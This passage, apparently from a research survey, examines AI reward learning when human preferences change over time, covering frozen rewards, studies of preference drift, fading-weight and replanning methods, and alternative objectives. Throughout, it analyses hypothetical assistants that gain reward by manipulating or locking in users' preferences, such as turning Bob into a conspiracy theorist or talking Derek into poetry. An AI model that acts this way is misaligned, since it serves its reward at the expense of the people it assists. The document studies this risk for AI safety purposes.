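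Even so, the kitchen example has a kind of lock-in that Bob's lacks. Influenced Bob stays influenced as a by-product, but the robot earns more reward when the person continues to like plates, because people who like plates deliver them. Fixing the reward therefore gives the robot a direct incentive to control the person's preferences. It can also leave exploration unrewarded. The person can discover that they enjoy onions only by delivering one, and the original reward function gives no credit for that discovery. Similarly, an assistant that keeps optimising for a new user's tastes in music from her first month would have little reason to play her anything that might change them.

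### What toy examples can prove

One counterexample, even a simple one, is enough to refute the claim that fixing the reward always removes the incentive to influence people. Carroll and colleagues defend their examples on this basis, as proofs that failures exist. They chose the scores themselves, as values that a reward-learning method might plausibly produce if it asked a person in each cognitive state. They used no data from real people, and they describe more realistic settings with real human data as an important direction for future work.

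Most of the examples with a frozen reward depend little on the exact scores. Influenced Bob is locked in as long as he scores conspiracy theories above inaction, so the best policy would be the same if the scores were 2 and 1 instead of 100 and −100. Derek's assistant makes him a poet as long as his ambitious self scores that life above his present one. The kitchen is an exception, because whether blocking yields more reward depends on numbers that Carroll and colleagues don't give. The best policy for natural Bob under the real-time objective also depends on the sizes of the scores, as well as on the length of the horizon.

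The assumptions about how people change matter much more. Lock-in like Bob's requires that getting what he wants keeps him wanting it, and that he would otherwise have stopped wanting it. The writer's curse requires that getting what the writer wants makes him stop wanting it. Both happen to real people, but the examples just assume them. If most preferences hardly respond to what an assistant does, a frozen reward will often be out of date and will seldom influence anyone.

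The examples also concern optimal policies for systems that know exactly how the person will change. Real training may not find such a policy. That is somewhat reassuring in the kitchen example, where the robot has to foresee that one onion will alter what the person does for the rest of the game. It is less reassuring in Bob's case, because a system can lock him in without any foresight by giving him what he once asked for.

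Some evidence suggests that AI systems can change what people want. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) presents research from the AI Security Institute with nearly 100,000 participants. In studies that followed people over time, they sought more AI companionship while enjoying it less. A system optimising a fixed reward based on what such people sought, rather than what they enjoyed, could keep supplying companionship they enjoyed less and less. But the studies did not test a fixed reward, so they can't show how often this would happen.

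## Evidence on how preferences change after the reward is learned

A fixed reward goes out of date when the person's preferences change. Researchers have measured how people change over periods from about a week to almost two decades. The study closest to testing a fixed reward covers only about a week.

### Kidney decisions over eight days

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, members of the public chose which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. They saw eight facts about each patient, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. The researchers invited them to five sessions, with up to three days between sessions. Each session contained 60 choices and took about 22 minutes. The results cover only the 404 of 1,410 participants who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. The 132 who completed all five took just over eight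 days on average.

Six of the choices appeared twice in every session, with the details shuffled so that participants wouldn't recognise them. For each choice, the researchers counted how often participants departed from their own most common answer. On average, they did so between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the choice. The rate was lowest when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient, and higher when the two patients were more evenly matched.

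The researchers then fitted a Bradley–Terry model to one participant's answers from one session and used it to predict that person's answers in later sessions, which is roughly what a developer with a frozen reward does. They also divided participants at the median by how consistently they answered the repeated questions, and again by how similar the models fitted to their successive sessions were. Of the participants, 147 were stable on both measures and 153 were unstable on both.

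For models fitted to the first session, a regression estimates an error rate on the next question of 13.9% for the stable group and 24.3% for the unstable group. The error rate then rises with the logarithm of the number of questions since that session. The paper doesn't give the logarithm's base. If it is the natural logarithm, the rate rises by about 2 percentage points for the stable group and 4 for the unstable group between the 10th and the 240th later question. If it is base 10, the rise is less than half as large. Either way, the increase is much smaller than the initial ten-point gap between the groups.

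The rise in the error rate was also uneven. Among the unstable participants, it was statistically significant for models fitted to the first, third and fourth sessions, but not for those fitted to the second, whose error rate rose faster among the stable participants. A developer could reasonably conclude that a reward fitted to this kind of choice loses a little accuracy in a week and predicts some people poorly from the first day.

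The personal models made fewer mistakes than a version of GPT-2 (a small language model from 2019) trained on everyone's answers together. In contrast, Eldagla and colleagues found almost no benefit from modelling individuals in chatbot data. However, the participants in this study each answered at least 180 questions on one topic, far more than most chatbot users would tolerate.

### Telling change from noise

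The count of departures from the most common answer doesn't show whether anyone's preferences changed, because it doesn't depend on the order of the answers. Suppose Alice answers the same question ten times over five sessions. If she picks the healthy dinner five times and then fast food five times, she has changed her mind completely, and the count is five. The count would also be five if she were undecided, tossed a coin each time and got five heads.

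One way to distinguish a change in preference from noisy answers is to ask the same question several times in January and several times in July, then compare how often two answers agree within a month and across months. If Alice's answers are noisy but her preference is steady, she might pick the healthy dinner 80% of the time in both months. Any two of her answers would then agree 68% of the time, as in the earlier example, whether or not they come from the same month. If her preference has changed and that 80% rate has moved, answers from different months agree less often than answers from the same month.

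| January rate | July rate | Agreement within a month (average) | Agreement between months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 68% | 68% |
| 80% | 60% | 60% | 56% |
| 80% | 50% | 59% | 50% |
| 80% | 20% | 68% | 32% |

The gap between the last two columns is the square of the change in the rate. A reversal from 80% to 20% produces a gap of 36 points, which is easy to notice, but a fall from 80% to 60% produces a gap of only 4 points.

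Comparing the two rates directly is more sensitive but still requires many answers. With ten answers in each month, the standard error of the difference between 80% and 60% is about 20 points, as large as the difference. Alice would have to answer 40 times in each month to halve the standard error. Developers who ask each user ten or twenty questions could detect a reversal if they asked again later, but they would probably miss a smaller change.

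A difference between two sessions may also be temporary. If Alice was in a bad mood throughout July, her July answers would agree with each other and disagree with January's. A third session in December would help show whether the change lasted. Rates of 80%, 20% and 80% would suggest a mood, while 80%, 20% and 20% would suggest a lasting change.

Even a lasting change in the answers can have more than one explanation. Over the kidney sessions, participants with consistent answers came to rely more on whichever fact they considered most important. They may have been taking a shortcut because they were tired, or they may have worked out what mattered to them. A developer would want to learn from the change only in the second case. According to *Moral Change or Noise?*, choices alone can't show which explanation is right, and researchers would need to know people's reasons.

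### Months and years

Most of the evidence over longer periods concerns personality and values, which shape preferences but are distinct from them. *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change* (Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky, 2017) followed 155 American college students for a year and another 203 for the four months around their graduation. The students rated their own personality traits and how much they cared about values such as achievement, security and tradition.

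Individual students' scores changed a good deal, but on most measures the average hardly moved because about as many students went up as went down. In the one-year study, students whose personality ratings fell overall dropped by about 12 points on a 100-point scale, and those whose ratings rose gained about 13. Some of this change was noise, since the correlation was only about 0.8 when a separate group answered the same short questionnaire twice in two weeks. Identical answers would have given a correlation of 1.

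This pattern matters for personal rewards. If Alice comes to care less about her health while another user comes to care more about theirs, a reward model fitted to the whole population could stay accurate for years while their individual models went out of date. A developer who checked only the population average would miss these changes.

*Stability and Change of Individual Differences in Ideal Partner Preferences* measured preferences more directly, by asking people what they wanted in a partner and asking again 13 years later. On average, they had come to care more about status and resources, and about warmth and trustworthiness, but less about vitality and attractiveness. When they described how their preferences had changed, they were right about warmth and attractiveness but wrongly thought that status and resources had become less important to them. Asking users whether their preferences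 have changed may therefore give the wrong answer, even when they are trying to be honest.

### Whether people foresee their own changes

In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) surveyed more than 19,000 people and found that, at every age, people thought they had changed a lot in the past ten years but would change relatively little in the next ten. This suggests that if developers tried to avoid the problem by asking people at the start how much they expect to change, the answers would be too low.

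One of their studies asked 7,130 adults about their favourite music, food, hobby and type of holiday, and about their best friend. Half reported whether each had been different ten years earlier, and the other half predicted whether each would be different ten years later. People predicted fewer changes than people ten years older reported. The gap was smaller among older participants but still present in those over 50.

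A smaller experiment with 170 adults measured the mistake in dollars. People said they would pay $129 on average to see their current favourite band in ten years' time. Others said they would pay $80 to see the band that had been their favourite ten years earlier. Accepting a frozen reward is similar, since the user commits now to having a present taste satisfied later.

Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that Quoidbach and colleagues had not followed anyone over time, so people might have exaggerated their past changes instead of underestimating their future ones. Quoidbach and colleagues had anticipated this, and compared their results with a study in which 3,808 adults took a personality test twice, about ten years apart. On a measure of agreement where higher numbers mean less change, the actual change in that study came to 0.52, compared with 0.51 for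 the past change their own participants reported and 0.65 for the future change those participants predicted. These figures suggest that people remember roughly the right amount of change and predict too little, but the two studies used different questionnaires, which makes the comparison less reliable.

Another of Jarrett's objections is harder to answer. Someone who expects to change but doesn't know in which direction may do best to predict no change. If a person is equally likely to become one point more outgoing or one point less, the average of the two outcomes is their current score.

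The questions about favourites have a similar weakness. Suppose each of a person's five favourites has a 40% chance of changing over ten years, and everybody knows this. Each favourite is still more likely to stay the same than to change, so a sensible person would predict no changes, yet the average person would report two of them ten years later. The gap would look like an illusion even though nobody had misjudged the odds. Quoidbach and colleagues also asked 1,163 people how much they would "change as a person", which avoids the issue of direction, and found the gap again. But that question is vague, so the answers tell us little about preferences in particular.

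Later studies did follow people over time, with mixed results. In the student studies, Molouki and colleagues found that students predicted less change than occurred, by about 0.7 standard deviations on average, and remembered less than occurred, by about 0.5. The students mostly failed to foresee changes for the worse. Those whose personality ratings fell by 12 points had predicted a rise of almost 4. Noise in the ratings probably explains part of the shortfall. A student whose personality stayed the same would still give slightly different ratings the second time, so if she had correctly predicted no change, the method would count her as having underestimated it.

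Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?*, used three surveys of 2,390 American adults, each about nine years apart, to compare how satisfied people expected to be with their lives and how satisfied they later were. They found that 37.7% predicted the amount of change accurately, 26.4% expected too much and 35.9% expected too little. Harris and Busseri count this against the illusion because most people were accurate or expected too much change, though more people expected too little than too much. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020) replied to the paper, and Busseri and Harris (2020) answered them. They disagreed about whether average trends or individual differences are the right test. The surveys also measured life satisfaction, which can rise without any change in what a person wants.

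The size of the effect seems to depend on who is answering and what they are predicting. *Cultural Differences in Susceptibility to the End of History Illusion* (Haas and Omura, 2021) found a larger gap between reported past change and predicted future change among Americans than among Japanese people. *Personality traits are less stable than people think* found that people underestimated change in at least 90% of comparisons for the main personality traits, compared with 37.5% for leisure and social life variables, which are closer to what an assistant would need to know.

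The evidence that people underestimate changes in themselves is therefore fairly strong for personality and weaker for preferences. The evidence on preferences is still a reason for caution about a user's early agreement to a frozen reward, since Alice may agree partly because she thinks her preferences will stay the same.

### Why preferences change

Jarrett's criticism of the concert experiment also shows how many causes a single change can have. He points out that people know things about their old favourite band that they can't yet know about their current one. They may have disliked its later albums, or already seen it play several times. Someone who now offers only $80 could have any of these reasons:

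- She has learned something about the world. She still likes the kind of music she always liked, but the band stopped making it.
- She has experienced the outcome. The first three concerts were wonderful and she doesn't need a fourth.
- She has grown older and would rather stay at home.
- The people around her now find the band embarrassing.
- A recommender system has been playing her something else.

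A frozen reward could account for the first reason if it scored concerts by kind of music instead of by band, and for the second if it included the number of concerts she had been to. The other three are more likely to change how she would score the same evening, which no description of the evening can account for.

Quoidbach and colleagues found that older people reported less past change and predicted less future change in their personality, values and preferences. A reward learned from a 60-year-old may therefore last longer than one learned from a 20-year-old. However, the study compared people of different ages at one time, so the result could partly reflect differences between generations. To explain the mistake about partners, *Stability and Change of Individual Differences in Ideal Partner Preferences* suggests that people may have become used to a higher standard of living without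 noticing that it had raised what they expected of a partner.

### Conversations with AI systems

The last cause differs from the others because the system optimising the reward could itself make the reward out of date. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* cites three experiments on how far AI systems can change people's minds. In 2023, Jakesch and co-authors found that writing with the help of an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy issues. In 2025, Salvi and co-authors reported that GPT-4 was more persuasive than human debaters 64.4% of the time when it had basic demographic information about its opponent.

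In the third experiment, Costello and co-authors (2024) found that short conversations with an AI system weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months. In Bob's case, an AI system did the reverse and turned him into a conspiracy theorist.

An effect that lasts two months is much longer-lived than a passing mood, so a conversation with one system could leave another system's reward out of date for some time. But these experiments measured opinions and beliefs, and a person can change their opinion about a policy without wanting anything different from an assistant. The AI Security Institute's finding that people sought more AI companionship while enjoying it less is closer to a change in preference. The debating experiment tested a system that was trying to persuade, so its result may overstate how much an assistant would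 change someone's views by accident while ordering dinner for them.

### A simulation of changing norms

Social norms change too, and an assistant tied to a person's old values might slow that person's adjustment to new ones. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* explores this with a mathematical model and a simulation, neither of which uses data from real people. The simulation has 1,000 people, each with a personal assistant. At every step, a person's values move slightly towards those of their neighbours, towards the values that best fit current conditions, and towards the assistant's record of what they used to value. Values also vary a little at random.

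Without neighbours or randomness, two equations describe a person and their assistant:

change in V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

change in M = λ(V − M)

V stands for the person's values, M for the assistant's record of them, and E for the values that fit current norms. The number w is how quickly the person learns from the norms, α is how strongly the assistant pulls the person towards its record, and λ is how quickly the assistant updates that record. If the norms drift at a steady speed v, the person eventually follows them at a fixed distance of

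v(α + λ) / (λw)

The table uses the simulation's default values for drift and learning, v = 0.002 and w = 0.05.

| Assistant's pull (α) | Speed of updating (λ) | Distance behind the norms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.44 |
| 0.1 | 0 (frozen) | grows without limit |

The last row, which comes from setting λ to 0 in the equations, is the closest to a frozen reward. The assistant's record then never changes, and the person's values drift at only w / (α + w) times the speed of the norms. With these numbers that is a third of the speed, so the gap between the person's values and the norms grows at every step.

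The researchers also simulated a sudden, very large change in norms. People adjusted quickly when their assistants' pull was weak (α = 0.1) but remained far from the new norms when it was strong (α = 0.5). Those under a strong pull also kept using their assistants, because people in the model stop only if an assistant's record no longer matches their values, and the records still matched. The researchers call this a "trust trap". In another version, the norms themselves respond to what people value, and assistants with a strong pull slow change across the whole society.

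Much of this follows from the model's assumptions. The researchers chose how strongly the assistants pull people toward their earlier values instead of measuring it, and the pull stays the same even when people use their assistants less. They also define a person's benefit by how well the person's values, and the assistant's record of them, fit current norms, so anything that slows people's adjustment to new norms counts as harm. They acknowledge that this is wrong when norms change for the worse, such as when human rights protections erode, because attachment to older values might then protect people. The persuasion experiments make some pull plausible, but none tested an assistant that reflects a person's earlier values back to them for months.

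## Updating the reward when preferences change

Developers can respond to changing preferences by letting the system keep learning after it starts to act. In the most limited version, developers still assume that the person has a single unchanging reward function, and the system only refines its estimate of it. The most ambitious methods try to predict how the person will change.

### Learning about one fixed reward

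In an assistance game, a person and an AI assistant work towards the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function. *AssistanceZero* (2025) credits the idea to Fern et al. (2014) and Hadfield-Menell et al. In the version that *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) sets out, the person acts first at each step and the assistant responds. The assistant assigns a probability to each reward function the person might have, and revises these probabilities as it observes the person. Unlike an assistant with a frozen reward, this assistant has a reason to keep paying attention to the person, because it is trying to earn a reward that it can't see.

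Alice's order of salad is evidence of her tastes only if she would have ordered something else had her tastes been different, so the assistant also needs a model of how her tastes determine her choices. It can consider a great many possible rewards, and *AssistanceZero* uses an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰ of them. In the standard game, though, the correct reward does not change.

As with assistants that estimate a user's fixed type, this causes a lag when the person changes. Suppose the assistant considers two hypotheses, that Alice prefers healthy dinners and that she prefers fast food, and starts with even odds. Under either hypothesis, she picks the dinner she prefers 80% of the time. A healthy choice is then four times likelier under the first hypothesis (0.8/0.2), so each one multiplies the odds by 4, and each fast-food choice divides them by 4. After 20 healthy dinners in a row, the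 odds that she prefers healthy food are

4²⁰ ≈ 1.1 trillion to 1

Then Alice's tastes reverse, and she orders only fast food. After ten of these orders, the assistant's odds that she prefers healthy dinners are still 4¹⁰ to one, or about a million to one. They return to even only after the 20th. If she had ordered a healthy dinner every week for five years, it would take another five years of weekly fast food orders for the odds to return to even.

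The assistant applies the rules of probability correctly, but neither of its hypotheses allows for a change of mind, so it has to treat the fast food as a run of accidents. The probability of ten such accidents in a row is about one in ten million. Even if Alice told the assistant that she had changed her mind, it would have no hypothesis under which this was true.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets the person have different preferences in every round, and scores each round by the preferences she has at the time. Scoring this way is safe in the game only because the whole sequence of preferences is fixed before play begins, so the assistant can't influence it. That assumption fits Alice's year of meals but not Bob's case, where the system can turn him into a conspiracy theorist.

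### Giving recent answers more weight

Giving older choices less weight is a simple way to shorten the lag. Suppose a choice made k weeks before the latest one counts γᵏ times as much, where γ is below 1. (This γ applies to past evidence, unlike the discount factor in reinforcement learning, which applies to future rewards.) The table repeats the calculation for several values of γ.

| γ per week | Odds after 20 healthy dinners | Fast-food orders needed to bring the odds back to even | Orders needed after a very long run of healthy dinners |
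|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no fading) | 1.1 trillion to 1 | 20 | As many as the healthy dinners |
| 0.95 | 53 million to 1 | 10 | 14 |
| 0.9 | 190,000 to 1 | 6 | 7 |
| 0.7 | 100 to 1 | 2 | 2 |

With fading, the lag no longer grows without limit as the assistant gets to know Alice.

The drawback of fading is that the assistant never gets to know Alice very well. With γ = 0.9, the weights of all her past choices add up to at most 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so a decade of dinners counts for no more than ten choices at full weight. With γ = 0.7, two fast-food orders in a row always reverse the assistant's conclusion. Even if Alice's tastes had never changed, any two consecutive orders would both be fast food 4% of the time (0.2²), and the assistant would wrongly conclude that her tastes had changed. Fading also gives little weight to old answers that are still true. If Alice said a year ago what she likes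 to eat at Christmas, her answer now has a weight of 0.9⁵², or about 0.4%.

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, apply the same idea to language models. Their version of direct preference optimisation lets the reward depend on time, and minimises

L = −Σ γ^(T − t − 1) ln P(chosen over rejected at time T), summing over all the comparisons

The loss is the usual one for fitting comparisons, except that each comparison is weighted by γ^(T−t), where T is the present and t is when the person made the comparison. Suppose the data cover 100 time steps and preferences changed at step 81. Only 20% of the comparisons reflect the new preferences, so unweighted training mostly learns the old ones. With γ = 0.95, the new comparisons carry about 65% of the total weight.

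To test the method, Son and colleagues took 10,000 comparisons from a public dataset and assigned each one to a random time step. One reward model determined the preferred answer before a chosen step, and another determined it afterwards. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter version of the language model Llama 2 and checked whether it agreed with the later preferences. The weighted method beat the ordinary ones by as much as 20% when the two reward models disagreed on most of the data and the change came late. It did as well as ordinary training when preferences didn't change.

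In another test, opinions on global issues drifted gradually from those of the United States towards those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. The weighted method predicted over 60% of the final preferences correctly, compared with about 55% for the ordinary methods. Son and colleagues also kept the ordinary loss and added the time step to each prompt, but this made little difference. Giving a model the date of each answer may therefore not be enough for it to learn how preferences change over time.

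Fading seemed to do no harm in the test where preferences didn't change because there was plenty of data. With about 100 comparisons per time step and γ = 0.95, the weights add up to about 2,000 comparisons. Alice's assistant, which sees one dinner choice a week, would have fewer than 20. Lower values of γ slowed training in a smaller synthetic test, although final accuracy was similar for values from 0.5 to 0.9.

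Choosing γ is harder outside an experiment. Son and colleagues prove an upper limit on the method's error, but their formula for γ requires a known limit on how much preferences can drift. In their third set of experiments, preferences switched from helpfulness to safety, and they calculated γ from the date of the switch, which a developer wouldn't know. The limit on the error also shrinks slowly as data accumulate. It is proportional to n^(−1/4) for n comparisons, compared with n^(−1/2) for standard methods that assume fixed preferences. Other things being equal, halving the error limit takes 16 times as much data, compared with 4 times for the standard methods.

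The policy stays fixed once training ends, so future users will interact with a model that reflects past preferences. Son and colleagues therefore liken their method to the initial-reward objective, although the reward it fixes is more recent.

### Retraining and replanning

Developers can instead relearn the reward at intervals and have the system replan each time. If they do this at every step, the system evaluates the whole of today's plan by Alice's preferences today, then discards it tomorrow and makes a new plan based on her preferences then. This is essentially Everitt and Hutter's TI-ignoring agent, which plans as if its present reward function will last.

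Carroll and colleagues worked out the best policies for their examples under this rule.

| Person at the start | Frozen initial reward | Relearning and replanning at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Derek, who is ambitious | Persuades him to become a poet, then keeps him one | Persuades him to become a poet, then stops once he is unhappy |
| A user who is new to clickbait | Always shows clickbait | Shows clickbait until the user is disillusioned, then shows news |
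| Bob, who is already influenced | Always shows conspiracy theories | The same |
| Diana, who is energised | Always nudges her to work out | The same |

Derek clearly benefits, because the replanning assistant switches to unhappy Derek's scores as soon as he becomes unhappy. But it still talks him into becoming a poet, because it uses ambitious Derek's scores to choose the first plan. That plan includes ten steps of poetry worth 100 points, but the assistant will never carry it out in full. If Derek's ambition came back after he gave up writing, the assistant would persuade him again, and he could spend years repeatedly taking up and abandoning poetry.

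Updating the reward doesn't help influenced Bob, because he endorses his current state whenever anyone asks. Carroll and colleagues conclude that even periodic retraining may not end lock-in. Replanning also makes no difference to the man who drinks too little water. The system still frightens him into drinking more at any horizon longer than one step.

Bob does better if he sometimes recovers on his own. Suppose again that he has a 10% chance of returning to his natural state after each showing. Once he returned, a system that relearns his reward at every step would find that he wants it to stop and, unlike a system with a frozen reward, would leave him alone from then on. This would take ten showings on average.

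How soon Bob is released depends heavily on when the developers retrain. If they retrained only at every tenth step, the system would keep using influenced Bob's scores in between, and would usually undo any recovery before they asked him again. He would have a 10% chance of being in his natural state at each retraining, so releasing him would take about ten retrainings, or 100 steps. Retraining therefore works best for people who change their minds decisively, as Derek does, or whom developers happen to ask during a brief doubt.

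### Modelling the change

Retraining detects a change only after it has happened. A system with even a crude model of how people change could do better. In the dinner example, suppose the assistant allows a 1% chance each week that Alice's preference has reversed. However many healthy dinners she orders, its odds that she prefers them never rise above about 300 to 1. Three fast-food orders in a row then bring the odds back to roughly even, whereas it took 20 when the assistant assumed she couldn't change.

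Some preferences change and revert quickly, so a method that fades old evidence would always be a little behind. Basu, Bıyık and colleagues (2019), in *Active Learning of Reward Dynamics from Hierarchical Queries*, studied drivers whose preferences depend on their mood. A calm driver might let another car merge, become irritated when it cuts in sharply, and block the next one. Their model gives each mood its own reward function and includes a rule for how a driver's latest experience changes the chance of being in each mood.

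Suppose that a sharp cut-in leaves a driver competitive 70% of the time and calm 30% of the time. When calm she lets the next car in 90% of the time, and when competitive 20%. Overall, she lets it in

0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 41% of the time

As with Alice's pooled answers, a single reward function fitted to these choices would describe her as almost indifferent.

Basu and colleagues ask questions in sequences because separate questions can't reveal what a user's mood depends on. The user first watches a short drive, which is meant to set the mood. She then chooses between two ways it could continue, and then between two continuations of the one she chose. If there are two possible moods, her mood could follow four sequences across the two answers, and the method adds up the probability of her answers under each. It picks the questions expected to rule out the most remaining possibilities.

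In simulations with five artificial users, this procedure recovered both reward functions, although it was slow to learn the rule for changing moods. Ten real people gave the highest ratings to drives based on their own learned rewards, which suggests that the method learned something about what they liked. But each person's two learned moods differed by only 6% to 12% in average reward, and the ratings didn't depend significantly on mood. Basu and colleagues suggest that legal driving leaves little room for moods to differ, and that a simulator may not make anybody angry. So the study doesn't show that modelling moods improved on a single fixed reward for these drivers.

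Behaviour can also change when the reward function doesn't, because people learn. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, simulated people who want the same thing throughout but don't at first know how to get it. In their simplest example, a person chooses between two buttons and receives an apple or a banana. If each button gives either fruit half the time, an expert knows that the choice makes no difference, so an observer can't infer from her presses which fruit she likes. But a beginner who presses a button, gets an apple and presses the same button again probably likes apples.

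The change in a learner's behaviour can therefore be evidence about the reward. Giles and Chan confirmed this with four reward functions that differ only by state-dependent bonuses, so that an expert behaves identically under all of them. After watching a fairly consistent learner for 500 attempts, their method identified the right function with near certainty, while watching the expert gave it no information. In a small grid world, however, learners revealed more than experts when their choices were noisy but less when their choices were precise.

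When the method wrongly treated a learner as an expert who wasn't learning, it did little better than guessing. The grid world had 25 possible reward functions, so a random guess would be right 4% of the time. Even after 181 attempts, the method gave the true function a probability barely above that. Assuming the wrong kind of learning did much less harm. For one type of learner, the true function still received a probability of at least 20% in most of the settings that Giles and Chan tried.

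The earliest attempts caused the most error in the method's inferences, which is another reason to be cautious about a new user's first choices. Giles and Chan take this as support for the common practice of letting people try a task before collecting data from them. For Alice, that could mean ignoring her first few weeks of orders. All their evidence comes from simulated learners, and nobody knows exactly how real people learn.

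*Learning What Matters Now* (Cao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent method, which infers which goals matter most in the current situation. The agent has several goals and a weight for each. In one example, the agent is queueing for food and can push in. Being fair matters most at first, but getting food matters more as the agent's energy runs out. At each step, a neural network takes the recent situation as input and produces a probability distribution over possible weights. The agent samples several sets of weights from it, picks the set with the highest predicted total, and acts on that set. During training, a penalty keeps the weights close to a default unless the evidence supports changing them.

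Cao and colleagues tested this in simulated environments where conditions change suddenly. In a maze with deadlines, moving hazards and limited energy, the agent reached the goal in 59.04% of attempts, compared with 1.12% for an agent with fixed weights. In the queue, it got the food in 39.95% of attempts, compared with 25.10% for the best of the simpler methods.

These are large improvements, but the preferences are the agent's own. The experiments involved no human data, and success meant completing a task the researchers had defined. An agent in a maze can reasonably adopt whatever priorities help it finish, but an assistant that chose a person's priorities this way would ignore her own view of them. Suppose it predicts that Alice can get 1 point of health and 5 points of pleasure from the food available this week. Weights of 0.8 on health and 0.2 on pleasure give 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8,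 while the reverse gives 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 5 = 4.2. The method would pick the second set because it gives the week a higher score, whatever Alice thinks. Cao and colleagues also add a training term that discourages the agent from giving weight to goals it can't currently achieve. This helps in a maze, but a person may want to keep caring about her health during a week when she can do little about it.

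### Predicting a change and causing it

A system that can predict how its actions affect someone's preferences can also use its predictions to change those preferences. Suppose Alice has a 1% chance each week of coming to prefer fast food if her assistant only takes her orders, and a 10% chance if it keeps suggesting burgers. An assistant that knew these figures could track her preferences more accurately, but it could also work out that suggesting burgers would shorten the average time until the change from 100 weeks to 10.

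How the assistant uses this information depends on its objective. If later Alice scores her favourite dinner one point higher than early Alice scores hers, an assistant optimising the real-time reward has an incentive to suggest burgers, because each week that her preference changes sooner adds a point. If Alice would go out for burgers by herself once she preferred them, an assistant optimising early Alice's reward has an incentive to discourage the change. A TI-ignoring assistant has no incentive to encourage or discourage it, though it may still change her preferences by accident.

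Some researchers want robots to influence people's preferences. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) considers people who are still finding out what they like, such as someone trying out desk arrangements. It argues that a robot can help them by modelling and influencing how they learn, and that the pair can outperform a person who learns poorly alone. Some ways of learning that would never reliably find the best option unaided can do so with the robot's help.

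*Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (2023) makes the link between prediction and influence more explicit. One of its robots plans with a model of how a person learns from the robot's actions. Another also helps the person, but assumes that they won't change. The first works harder at the start to bring the person's understanding into line with its own, so it has to help less later and does better on the task overall. The second doesn't make this early effort because it doesn't predict that doing so would change the person. The researchers also investigated whether a robot could change which tray a simulated person wanted to put an object in. They expected this kind of influence to emerge from planning with the model, without anyone programming it separately.

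In these robotics tasks, the researchers assume a correct goal, so they can treat influence towards it as teaching. Nobody has such a goal for Alice, whose earlier and later selves disagree about what it should be. The same planning method would lead her to healthier habits if its designers gave it early Alice's reward, and could lead her to abandon those habits if they gave it a reward that she could satisfy more easily after changing.

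Leaving preference change out of the model isn't a safe alternative. Carroll and colleagues argue that most AI systems will affect people's preferences whether or not their developers intend it, and that developers need to model the change to reduce any harm it causes. For example, developers can't tell whether an assistant made Alice lose interest in her health unless they can estimate what would have happened without it. Objectives that limit an AI's influence on preferences need the same kind of estimate.

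Learning how real people's preferences change is hard, and Carroll and colleagues avoid the problem in their examples by assuming that the designer knows every reward function the person could have and exactly how each action would change it. They still find no objective that handles all the examples well, which they take as evidence that the difficulty doesn't come from uncertainty about people's preferences. Given the same perfect information about Bob, one designer could build a system that leaves him alone and another could build one that makes him a conspiracy theorist, depending on whose scores they chose to maximise.

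## Comparison with other choices of whose evaluation counts

Carroll and colleagues compare the initial-reward objective with seven others. Most differ from it in whose scores count, and some also restrict how far ahead the system plans or how it may affect the person.

| Objective | Who scores each step | What it fixes in the initial-reward objective | What it makes worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as they are at that step | Counts the unhappiness of later selves | Rewards the system for making people easier to please |
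| Final reward | The person as they are at the end | Gives weight to hindsight | Ignores every earlier self, so changing the person's mind is even more rewarding |
| Natural-shifts reward | The person as they would have been at that step without the system | Follows changes that would have happened anyway | Gives no credit for helping someone improve on their natural development |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person as they are at that step, provided the system does not alter how they develop | Rules out influence, including lock-in | Rules out good influence too, and often permits only inaction |
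| Myopic reward | The person as they are now, for the next step only | Follows changes of mind and rules out long-term plans to influence people | Ignores delayed harm and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen by the designers | Doesn't depend on the date when developers learned the reward | Requires a contestable choice, and can still change the person |
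| ParetoUD | Every version of the person that could arise, each scoring the whole plan | Leaves no version worse off than under inaction, by its own scores | Often permits only inaction |

### Giving the scores to another self

The real-time objective takes account of poet Derek's misery, but it also favours turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist. It can even go against a preference that never changes. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a system can act or do nothing, and acting puts the person in an altered state for the next step. The person gives inaction 5 points and action 0 in the original state, and 25 and 20 in the altered state, so they prefer inaction by 5 points in both.

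Over ten steps, constant inaction earns 10 × 5 = 50. Acting nine times and stopping on the last step earns 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185, so the real-time objective favours acting even though both selves prefer inaction. The altered person's higher scores may only reflect a more generous scale. The initial-reward objective avoids this mistake, because a policy that every self ranks first also comes first by the initial self's scores.

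The final-reward objective replaces θ₀ with θ_H, the person's state at the end. The main argument for it is that people are often better judges of an experience afterwards. But the system can change the state from which the person judges. With a horizon of one step, showing Bob conspiracy theories earns 100 points under this objective, because he is already influenced by the end of the step, while doing nothing earns 10. Under the real-time objective, the system would leave him alone at that horizon, because natural Bob would score being shown conspiracy theories at −100.

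The natural-shifts objective tries to follow a person's development without rewarding the system for changing it. It maximises the expected value of

Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | inaction) R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

Another choice is to weight each possible self's evaluation by the probability that the person would have been in that state if the system had done nothing. Suppose Bob starts influenced, with a horizon of three steps. Under inaction he would be natural from the second step on, so his influenced self's evaluation counts for the first step and his natural self's for the other two. The best policy shows him conspiracy theories once and then stops, for a total reward of 100 + 10 + 10 = 120. Under the initial-reward objective, the best policy would show them at all three steps.

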